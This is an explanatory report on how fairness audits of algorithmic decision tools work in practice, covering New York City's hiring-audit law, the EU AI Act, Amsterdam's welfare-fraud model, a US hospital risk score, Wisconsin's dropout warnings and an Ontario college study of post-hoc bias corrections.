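In practice, employers decide whether the law covers them. Under the city's rules, a tool falls under the law only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a human's. The law firm Fisher Phillips notes that employers whose managers play the predominant role in the decision can properly say the law does not apply. So two companies could use the same software on the same applicants, and only one would need an audit. State legislators have proposed bills to close this loophole and let applicants sue employers and software vendors.

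In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues checked what employers had published a few months after enforcement began. They had 155 students act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each. The researchers then verified the results and wrote to the employers to ask what the students had missed. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, and 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit.

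Compliance with the audit requirement was somewhere between 5%, if all 391 employers used covered tools, and 100%, if only the 18 that posted audits did. Nobody outside the companies knows where in that range it fell. An employer without a visible audit may use no such software, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its software, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have posted the report somewhere obscure. It may also have read the results and kept them private. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their letters, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

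### Audits that employers keep private

An employer might pay for an audit and then hide it because publishing can be riskier than breaking the law. The city can fine the employer at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 over a year for one continuing violation. A published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a discrimination case that costs the employer far more.

People who work in the audit industry told interviewers that this happens. According to Wright and colleagues, several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered system and declined to post it. Interviewees also thought that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths guideline. Yet only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. (Wright and colleagues put the share above 0.8 at 96%, but their counts make it 98%.)

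Selective publication could produce that contrast. Suppose 60 of 100 audited tools have a low ratio, and employers publish only 4 of those 60 audits but 36 of the other 40. Readers would then see good results in 90% of the published audits. The interviews are still anecdotal, because auditors know only their own clients and gave impressions rather than counts. Wright and colleagues found one employer that had taken down a report with low ratios in two categories, but the employer may have stopped using the tool.

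### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits, which means many employers published unflattering numbers.

This finding is closer to Wright's than it looks. If 3% of all ratios are low, an audit with 20 ratios has a 46% chance of including at least one low ratio (1 − 0.97²⁰). Some low ratios will be due to chance in small groups. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none from comparisons by sex alone.

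Many audits contain little information about the employer that posted them. The rules let an auditor pool records from several employers that use the same software. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all used tools from the vendor HireVue, and the reports they posted appeared to share the same underlying analyses. Readers usually can't tell how much of the data came from the employer itself, which might contribute very few records. Cen and Alur note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that employers may also leave out certain periods if they disclose the omission.

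When there are too few real records, auditors may use test data. About 16% of the reports did so. In one, the auditor generated the applicants' scores at random, so the results can't be used to judge the real tool. In another, every group had the same selection rate.

Missing information is a more common problem, since 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If x applicants have not given their sex, the women's selection rate must satisfy

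selected/(applicants + x) ≤ women's selection rate ≤ (selected + x)/(applicants + x),

where "selected" and "applicants" count only the women known to be women. Suppose the tool advanced 40 of 100 known women, and another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women, the women's rate could be anywhere from 27% to 60%. Against a rate of 50% for men, the reported ratio of 0.8 could really be anything from 0.53 to 1.2.

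Under these extreme assumptions, the true values of 70% of the reported ratios could be below 0.8. If the unidentified applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure would be 28%. Neither figure estimates how many tools discriminate. An employer could narrow the range with little effort by publishing how many of the unidentified applicants advanced, but the law does not require it.

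In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio exceeded 1, which should be impossible because the denominator is the selection rate of the most-selected group. Auditors had disagreed about which groups were eligible for the comparison, partly because the rules let them leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This exemption mostly removes Indigenous applicants.

### Enforcement

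In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) quotes the review's conclusion that enforcement was "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, whereas the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

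Those 17 instances suggest that the city overlooked a good deal, though they were only possible violations. According to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by the local news site 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city struggled most when employers had neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. These are the same cases that the students could not resolve. The city relied on complaints, but applicants who don't know that software rejected them wouldn't know to complain. The city has since promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting, which conducts these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.

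### Federal policy in late 2026

The federal government is abandoning the four-fifths guideline, although the statute behind it, Title VII, remains in force. An executive order of April 2025 called for eliminating disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". That December, the Justice Department effectively ended such liability under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers federally funded programs. The department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded on June 9 that the EEOC's existing interpretations of Title VII, including the Uniform Guidelines, "embrace an unconstitutional reading" of the law.

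The opinion does not have the force of law, so employers can still lose disparate-impact cases (Crowell & Moring, *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). Former EEOC leaders published a rebuttal on July 1, calling the opinion legally flawed and risky for employers who rely on it.

The EEOC also plans to rescind its part of the guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the agency projected in its agenda a final decision in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. Law360 reports in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* that the agency had sent the proposal to the White House for review. It apparently had not issued a final rule by early December.

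The administration's main objection is that the guidelines push employers to discriminate. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the employer could raise the ratio from 0.7 to 0.8 by advancing five more women because they are women, which would be intentional discrimination. The guidelines do create that temptation, but an employer can lawfully keep a test with a ratio of 0.7 if the job requires it. If the job doesn't require the test, dropping it also benefits qualified men who failed it.

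On December 8, 2026, the EEOC voted 2–1 to stop requiring large companies to report their workers' race and sex each year, as NPR reports in *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). New York City's Local Law 144 defines its race and sex categories by reference to that report, so the city may have to write its own.

### Whether a crude metric is worth requiring

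The abolished federal reports were even cruder than an impact ratio. They counted a company's workers by job category and did not show who had applied. They seldom proved discrimination by themselves, but investigators often looked at them first when opening an inquiry. NPR reports that they played a role in many of the cases through which the EEOC has recovered billions of dollars since the 1960s. Karla Gilbride, the agency's former general counsel, says investigators could use them to see quickly which employers to focus on. Andrea Lucas, its current chair, replies that companies had misused the reports to justify hiring by race and sex, and that the agency can still subpoena such data. But the agency has to pick a company before it can issue a subpoena.

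New York's audits could help investigators in the same way. They show outsiders that some tools have much lower ratios for certain combinations of race and sex, which would have been hard to learn otherwise. The law has also led at least one employer to stop using automated tools for New York jobs, though it told Wright and colleagues that it used them elsewhere. Whether applicants benefited depends on the decisions of the recruiters who replaced the software, and the law doesn't require anyone to audit those decisions.

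But the city relies mainly on applicants to use this information, by reading the audits and avoiding employers with biased tools. The students clicked through an average of 19 pages looking for an audit report, often without finding one, and the reports they found explained too little to guide a decision. Applicants who need work may also not be able to turn down an employer because of an impact ratio.

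The audits can also mislead. Gerchick and colleagues found that one vendor said its audit had ensured its screening was "not influenced by any biases", and that one auditor said tools had "passed" when most applicants' demographic data were missing. A low ratio is a good reason to investigate, but a high one could come from the median cut-off, pooled records or invented applicants. The metric therefore seems worth requiring if an agency receives every audit and can follow up the bad ones, but much less so if it is mainly used in advertising.

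Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register an audit with the enforcement agency before using a tool, and that the agency keep a public archive. They also want auditors to measure gaps at the cut-offs employers actually use. Ending null compliance would also require employers that consider themselves exempt to say so and give their reasons.

### European rules on which uses are allowed

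No impact ratio, however high, can show that an employer ought to use a tool at all. The EU's AI Act addresses that question directly. Since February 2025 it has banned a short list of practices, including:

- inferring people's emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits
- building face recognition databases by collecting photographs indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras
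- scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified or unrelated penalties
- live face recognition by police in public places, apart from exceptions such as searching for a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack.

A school that wants to monitor its pupils' emotions can't make the software legal by proving that it works equally well for every race. Legislators have judged these uses to be wrong, a moral question that group metrics leave out. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, which is much more than New York's penalties.

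Disputes then shift to what the Act's wording covers. The Act does not count pain or tiredness as emotions. A video-interview tool that claims to detect enthusiasm probably falls under the ban on emotion recognition, but a vendor might argue that its product measures conscientiousness, a personality trait, even if both tools analyse the same facial movements. The word "solely" narrows the ban on crime prediction, so a risk score like COMPAS that also uses a defendant's criminal record would probably escape it and count as high-risk instead. Police may still search recorded footage after a demonstration, under stricter conditions, so the Act only partly addresses the objection to being watched.

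Most of the systems that fairness researchers study are in the high-risk category, which includes hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. The Act permits these uses, but providers must manage risks, examine their data for bias, keep records and make human oversight possible. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) says that the quality management systems the Act requires appear to be a kind of audit. The Act doesn't prescribe an impact ratio or any other fairness metric, but it does require an appropriate level of accuracy. A hiring tool that scored people at random ought to fail that requirement, though it would do very well in New York City's bias audit, which measures impact ratios.

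Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the duties for uses such as hiring until as late as December 2027.

Providers of high-risk systems can also partly decide for themselves whether the duties apply to them. A tool on the high-risk list can be exempt if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task and does not materially influence the decision, which resembles New York's exemption for tools that only assist a manager. But the European exemption never covers systems that profile people, as most software that ranks applicants does. A provider that claims the exemption must also write down its reasons and give them to the authorities on request, whereas a New York employer that considers its tool exempt can post nothing.

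## Systems in use: welfare, health care and education

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications for investigation. The city did much of what the AI Act would later require for high-risk systems. It tested the model for bias, assessed its effects on human rights, consulted the people it would affect and let journalists examine it. The city abandoned the model after trying it on real applicants.

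### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), published with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, describes the project. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* provides the technical analysis.

Smart Check was meant to replace the caseworker who decides which applications look suspicious. It computed a risk score from 15 facts, such as an applicant's assets and number of registered addresses, and sent anyone who scored above 0.56 to an investigator. It did not use gender, nationality or age. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, and they find nothing wrong in more than half of cases. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors among them and save €2.4 million a year.

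The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. Its target variable was whether a case had been "investigation-worthy", which the city admitted was partly a subjective judgment. These are the first model's results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
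| Wrongly flagged, among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. The city chose to equalise the figures in the second row, which it called the "false positive share", to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected the last row, the basis of predictive parity, as too focused on the model's efficiency.

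The city's choice would still leave honest non-Dutch applicants at a higher risk of being flagged than honest Dutch ones. The table implies that 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch ones needed no investigation. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of each whole group, the false positive share would be equal, but the model would flag 28% of the honest Dutch applicants and 37% of the honest non-Dutch ones.

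The city then ran the model on recent applications without any consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones. To correct this, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones, and it did the reverse for the other cases. This weakened the link the model had learned between wrongdoing and traits more common among non-Western applicants.

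The correction nearly eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western applicants on the city's chosen metric. But Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in the share of flags that were wrong had widened, and that the model now treated full-time parents worse relative to other people. The city had not checked for bias against parents.

### The live pilot

In the summer of 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected Smart Check model. It now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men, whereas the first model had wrongly flagged men more often. Smart Check also sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved investigation.

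The extra investigations probably happened because the model was trained on unusually suspicious cases. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the people they screened, so the model would probably need a higher cut-off in ordinary use. This doesn't explain why the bias changed direction. The correction doesn't easily explain that either, at least for gender, because it targeted only nationality and left the gap between men and women in place.

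Some of the reversal may have been due to chance. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a rate 22% higher for women. Even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women, a gap at least that large would appear about 16% of the time. A pilot of this size could reveal severe bias, but it was too small to measure moderate bias precisely.

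In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. He later said that a pilot that showed "enormous bias" would have been hard to justify. The team had wanted about another year to improve the model. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

Stopping the model did not end the bias, because the city had also tested its caseworkers and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, the same groups that fared worse in the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called the cancellation "a decision to go back to the analog process". It is unclear whether that process was better than the model. The two published accounts disagree about whether caseworkers screened the same applications during the pilot. Lighthouse Reports says that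 the model replaced them completely, which would have left the city with no direct comparison.

Privacy law prevented the city from handing over individual records, so the journalists also depended on the city for their figures. The city ran the journalists' tests and returned totals, but it could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers.

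### The objection from welfare recipients

The Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, had opposed Smart Check long before the pilot. In March 2022 it wrote to the city that the experiment affected people's basic rights and "should be discontinued". The council said only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring every applicant was disproportionate. Its members thought the city should deal with the rising cost of living, burdensome paperwork and its own distrust of recipients.

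Caseworkers already screened every application for suspicious details, so a model that flagged fewer people than they did would spare some applicants an investigation. This answers part of the objection. Anke van der Vliet, a council member, said the council had wanted to know whether the system would be to her advantage or disadvantage, and fewer needless investigations would have been an advantage. But the council also objected to the city using personal data to rate how suspicious each applicant was, and lower error rates would not have changed that.

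In response to the council's advice, the city used fewer variables in the model and dropped age. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) calls the advice "valuable input on the design and use of this algorithm", which is true but leaves out that the council had asked the city to stop. The consultation let recipients influence how the model worked, but not whether the city built it.

Better procedures may not win over people who object to the task. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports on research in which the prospect of a right of appeal made benefit recipients trust AI in welfare decisions slightly more but did not change their basic opposition to it.

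Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, said it had used every tool that experts in responsible AI recommend on something that was "fundamentally a bad idea". He suggested building an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. It could use the same kind of data and software, and after a false positive someone would usually receive an unnecessary letter instead of being investigated.

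### A health-care score that predicted spending

Many American hospitals and insurers run programs that give patients with complex illnesses extra appointments and a team of nurses. Places are expensive, so commercial software chooses candidates by scoring patients on their predicted needs. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined a widely used tool using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically considered patients for its program if their scores were in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider others who scored above the 55th percentile. Stoyanovich and Wood reprint the full paper in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, a reader for their data science course.

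The tool predicted patients' medical spending in the coming year, and by that standard it treated Black and white patients almost equally. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, spending that year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. The software did not use race, and an auditor who checked its calibration against spending would have found little wrong.

The researchers then applied the same test to illness. At the score that triggered automatic consideration, Black patients were sicker on average than white patients, with 4.8 chronic conditions compared with 3.8.

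These two results are compatible because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year, on average, than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Suppose a white patient will cost $10,000 next year and an equally ill Black patient will cost $8,199. A model that predicts both costs perfectly will give the white patient the higher score, so better predictions of spending can't remove this bias. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes of the spending gap, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of doctors and discrimination by doctors.

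Spending was not an absurd choice. Insurers record it carefully, sicker people usually cost more, and one aim of the program was to reduce costs. To see how much the choice mattered, the researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the target variable. They looked at the patients each model placed in the top 3%:

| Target variable | Share of these patients who were Black | Share of all spending | Share of all active chronic conditions |
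|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable spending, such as on emergencies | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Selecting patients by predicted illness rather than predicted spending nearly doubled the proportion who were Black. The patients selected this way also had more active chronic conditions, though they accounted for less of the hospital's spending. In a separate simulation of enrolment in the program, 17.2% of the patients with the highest predicted spending were Black, compared with 29.2% of those with the worst predicted health.

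The paper's abstract gives a larger change, from 17.7% to 46.5%, but that figure comes from a different exercise. The researchers repeatedly replaced a healthier white patient just above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The result measures the size of the disparity, not what a hospital would achieve just by changing the target variable.

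Doctors corrected little of the bias, although they could use their own judgment. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked the sickest of them.

Counts of chronic conditions can be biased too, since a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. The researchers therefore also compared measurements such as blood pressure and blood sugar. At the same score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, so differences in diagnosis were not causing the disparity.

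The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. Black patients in its data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers changed the target to a combination of health and spending, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. They planned to release an improved version. Obermeyer and colleagues did not measure whether patients became healthier as a result.

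This case is the most favourable to fairness metrics of those discussed here. The researchers found the bias with a standard metric, calibration, by comparing scores with illness instead of spending, and the remedy kept the software and the program. But someone first had to notice that spending was the wrong outcome and get medical records to check it. A vendor that tested the score only against spending, its own target variable, could have honestly advertised it as fair.

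### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Schools also use predictions to decide whom to help. In 2012 Wisconsin's education department launched the Dropout Early Warning System, which estimated each middle-school student's chance of finishing high school on time. It used more than 40 facts about the student, including test scores, race and family income. Counsellors reviewed the results when new students arrived in ninth grade, and the department advised them to start with students the system rated high-risk.

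*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated nearly a decade of these predictions. The system was good at sorting students. Almost 97% of those it rated low-risk graduated on time, though 70% of those it rated high-risk did too.

Those figures don't show whether the warnings helped. High-risk students might have done even worse without them, or the warnings might have made no difference. To find out, Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just on either side of a cut-off. Students just above and below the high-risk line should be alike in most other ways. If those on the high-risk side graduate noticeably more often, the label, or the help it led to, is a plausible cause.

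The high-risk label raised a student's chance of graduating on time by an estimated 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2% to 12%. The warnings may have done considerable good, but the data are also consistent with no effect or a slight harm. The result remained inconclusive when the analysis was limited to schools that actively used the system. The method also measures the effect only for students near the cutoff for the label, not for those at greatest risk.

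Earlier randomised trials leave similar doubt. In 2014 the federal education department randomly assigned about half of 73 schools to adopt a warning system. According to Perdomo and colleagues, chronic absence fell slightly after a year but other outcomes, such as low grades, did not improve. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) describes the same trial more favourably, as evidence that warnings can reduce both absence and course failure. A second trial, in 41 schools, had similar findings. Both trials were too short to follow most students to graduation.

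Perdomo and colleagues found that the system's predictions were more accurate for non-white students but could still favour white students over non-white students at equal risk. This could happen if, for example, the system exaggerated white students' risk and got everyone else's right. The errors would then move white students up the queue for help. An auditor who assumed that the group with more accurate predictions was better off would have wrongly concluded that the system favoured non-white students.

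Some students objected to the label itself. Kennise Perry, who had attended schools in Milwaukee, told The Markup in *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) that listing children as high-risk meant "you're already labeling them". *Beyond "Fairness"* (2021) argues more broadly that dropout prediction reproduces structural injustice however accurate it is, partly because it continues a history of stigmatising students who leave school. That argument seems too sweeping if a warning leads to useful help for the student, but much stronger if the student gets only the label.

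### Funding schools instead of scoring students

Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether the state needed individual scores. Wisconsin's school districts are highly segregated by income and race, and five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. Facts about a school and its district, such as size, budget and average family income, predicted dropping out nearly as well as the full model. Within the same school, students' race, gender and test scores were only weakly related to whether they graduated.

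The researchers showed that the state could raise graduation rates at least as much by directing help to students at struggling schools as by using individual scores. This approach would be cheaper and easier to explain, and the state would not have to label any child. Perdomo told The Markup that it was "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes".

Perdomo and colleagues assume that help works equally well for any student who isn't already very likely to graduate. That might be true of extra teachers or smaller classes. But if the available help is a weekly meeting for students who have stopped attending, a school still has to find those students, and individual records would be useful. Perdomo and colleagues also warn against applying the result to places less like Wisconsin, such as New York City.

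In October 2023 the state withdrew the warnings from schools. In a letter, Wisconsin's education department (DPI) called this a pause to explore tools that would meet the current needs of staff and students.

### Six corrections to a college warning system

Wisconsin built its own system, but many colleges buy theirs from vendors whose contracts forbid them to inspect or retrain the model. If the predictions look unfair, a college can do little except adjust them afterwards. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested six methods of adjustment on the records of 168,550 students at a public college in Ontario.

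They could not run the tests on the vendor's model, so they trained a substitute on half the records and treated it as if it were locked. They used a quarter of the records to set up the corrections and the remaining 42,138 to measure the results. The records were real, but they simulated the limits in the vendor's contract, and no adviser acted on the corrected predictions. The experiment shows how each method would have changed the list of students flagged for help, but not whether those students would have done better.

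The substitute model predicted whether a student would complete a program within the permitted time. A wrongly flagged student takes up an adviser's time and may feel singled out. A student who is struggling but isn't flagged gets no call from an adviser at all. The table gives the results for domestic and international students, with "struggling" meaning those who did not complete their program:

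| Correction | Domestic students flagged | International students flagged | Struggling domestic students missed | Struggling international students missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4% | 8.4% | 43.8% | 56.3% |
| Retune one cut-off for everybody | 20.6% | 8.4% | 49.9% | 56.4% |
| Fit a separate model to each group's scores | 24.4% | 8.4% | 43.8% | 56.3% |
| Change uncertain predictions by group | 28.7% | 7.9% | 38.4% | 58.2% |
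| Reverse predictions with high "bias scores" | 24.4% | 8.8% | 43.8% | 55.1% |
| Replace predictions that seem to depend on group | 24.4% | 4.4% | 43.8% | 77.3% |
| Force nearly equal flag rates | 53.0% | 56.4% | 16.4% | 8.7% |

Two methods changed little or nothing. Adjusting the cut-off narrowed the gap in flags, but mainly by missing more struggling domestic students. Forcing equal rates came closest to demographic parity, but it flagged about half the students. With 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have to contact 100 people in the first weeks of term. This workload is partly due to the researchers' choice of a 50% target. A 20% target would mean 40 students per adviser but would miss many more struggling students.

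The gap in flags was not clear evidence of unfairness, because the rates in the table imply that about 34% of domestic students and 16% of international students did not complete their programs. Before any correction, about four in five flagged students in each group were struggling, so the predictions came close to predictive parity. As with COMPAS, a college that equalised one metric would have to accept a gap in another.

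### Corrections that favoured the wrong group

Two of the methods widened the gap in flags. Both require the disadvantaged group to be specified, and the software in the researchers' versions treated the smallest group as disadvantaged. In this case, the smallest group was international students, whom the model already predicted would succeed more often than domestic students. The method that replaced predictions changed 706 of them, all for international students, and removed nearly half of that group's flags.

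To check the cause, McConvey and colleagues designated the group with the lowest predicted success rate as disadvantaged and reran both methods. The method that changed uncertain predictions then reduced the gap in flags from 16.1 percentage points to 8.6, but it missed 49.9% of struggling domestic students, up from 43.8%. The other method changed no predictions, because its remaining rules worked only for a minority group.

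McConvey and colleagues treat a prediction of success as the favourable one, so by their measure international students were already favoured before the correction. But a flag is supposed to bring help, and the model missed more than half of the international students who were struggling. From their point of view, they were already at a disadvantage, and the correction made it worse by predicting that many of them would succeed. No formula can determine which group a correction should help without information about what advisers do with a flag and whether students benefit.

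### Fairness theatre

The clearest problem appeared when the researchers used bias scores to correct for gender. They aimed for equal opportunity, which here means wrongly flagging successful men and women at the same rate.

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12.2% | 3.7% | 23.0% | 8.6% |
| Successful students wrongly flagged | 3.4% | 0.2% | 6.9% | 0.5% |
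| Struggling students missed | 56.1% | 83.7% | 40.6% | 73.4% |

The correction narrowed the gap between men and women in every row, which brought the model closer to demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds. But this was a case of levelling down, because the corrected model flagged far fewer people and most struggling students of both sexes would now get no help.

McConvey and colleagues use the term "fairness theatre" for such results, in which the metrics on a college's dashboard improve while the errors that affect students stay the same or get worse. Unlike fairness hacking, the term doesn't imply deliberate deception. A college could apply a recommended method in good faith, see the gaps close and never learn that its advisers were now missing most of the struggling students. Publishing the number of students missed would reveal the problem.

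These numbers come from one college and a substitute model, and the researchers don't expect the exact rates to recur elsewhere. They wrote their own versions of the six methods, so other products based on the same ideas may not share the flawed assumption about group size. The data had no usable information on race or disability. Only 154 of the 168,550 students were in the "unknown gender" category, too few for reliable results.

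### What the fairness tests changed

In Amsterdam, a fairness test first helped a disputed project continue and then helped end it. The Participation Council had already told the city to stop, for reasons the test did not address. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said of the corrected model, "Because it was fair … we could continue the process." This supports the charge that passing a bias test can help a contested task go ahead. But the city, which had not stopped in response to the council's letter, did stop when the same test gave a bad result.

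The task itself is less questionable in the other cases. Few people would object to a program that gives very ill patients more care, so changing the target variable was a sensible remedy. Most people would also accept Wisconsin's goal of helping students graduate, but the evidence suggests that scoring each child may be unnecessary.

The four cases show how much a fairness result can depend on choices people make in good faith. Amsterdam's first model looked biased against one nationality group or the other, depending on the metric, the hospital score looked fair until researchers measured it against a different outcome, and the Ontario corrections depended on a guess about who was disadvantaged. None of the cases includes evidence that anyone manipulated a fairness metric on purpose, but someone who wanted to mislead could make the same choices, and an outsider would struggle to tell the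 difference.

Only the Wisconsin study estimated an effect on people's later lives, and its estimate was imprecise. The other studies counted errors or compared who would be selected, so they don't show whether an investigation pushed a family into debt or whether a nurse's calls kept a patient out of hospital.

### Looking for a measured benefit

Four cases can't show how often fairness work fails. Journalists look for systems that harm people, so they have little to report when an agency finds a problem, fixes it and carries on. Companies may also prefer not to announce that an earlier version of their product was biased. Lighthouse Reports chose Amsterdam partly because the city had tried so hard to make its system fair. Rotterdam, by contrast, said it had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

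*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which advising based on student data raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. The trial is strong evidence that a warning can help when a university follows it with good advice, but it tested the advising program rather than a fairness check.

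The hospital score comes closest to a case where correcting a bias is shown to have helped people. A fairness check found a serious bias, and changing the target variable removed 84% of it in the manufacturer's data. Researchers would still need to show that hospitals adopted the new score, that more of the sickest Black patients enrolled, and that their health improved.

Simple comparisons over time can't establish a tool's effect. In 2017, New Jersey adopted risk assessments for defendants awaiting trial, and pretrial detention later fell by 67%. But the state was also moving away from cash bail, and Liu, Raji and colleagues caution that the effects of such tools are hard to separate from those of wider reforms. A comparison with similar places that kept their old policies would be more informative, provided that outcomes in both had followed the same trend before the change.

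A randomised trial would be better still. A hospital network could assign some clinics to the old score and others to the new one, then compare emergency visits and blood pressure for patients of each race. It could also compute both scores for everyone and focus on patients whom only one score would select. If the program had too few places for all of those patients, a lottery would allocate the places fairly and let the network measure who benefited most.

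Such trials have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in graduation from 70% to 75%, researchers would need about 1,250 students with the new system and 1,250 without it. Detecting a 5-point difference in the system's effect between two equally large groups of students would take about four times as many. Trials that assign whole schools or clinics usually need even more people, because students at the same school tend to have similar results.

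Where a trial is impossible, an agency can learn something from a cut-off, as in the Wisconsin study. A change of model or cut-off can also help, because it moves some people across the cut-off for reasons unrelated to changes in their own lives. For a system like Smart Check, a city could have caseworkers and the model screen the same applications separately. Investigators would then review every application that either flagged, plus a random sample of the rest, without knowing which applications each had flagged. This would allow a fair comparison of the caseworkers' and the model's errors, but the city would also have to follow applicants afterwards to learn how the investigations affected them.

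Researchers also need to record whether anyone uses the predictions. Liu, Raji and colleagues describe a large pilot in which researchers randomly chose which caseworkers could see software's suggestions for helping people find jobs. The caseworkers largely ignored the suggestions. Correcting them for bias might have improved every metric without changing the help any job-seeker received.
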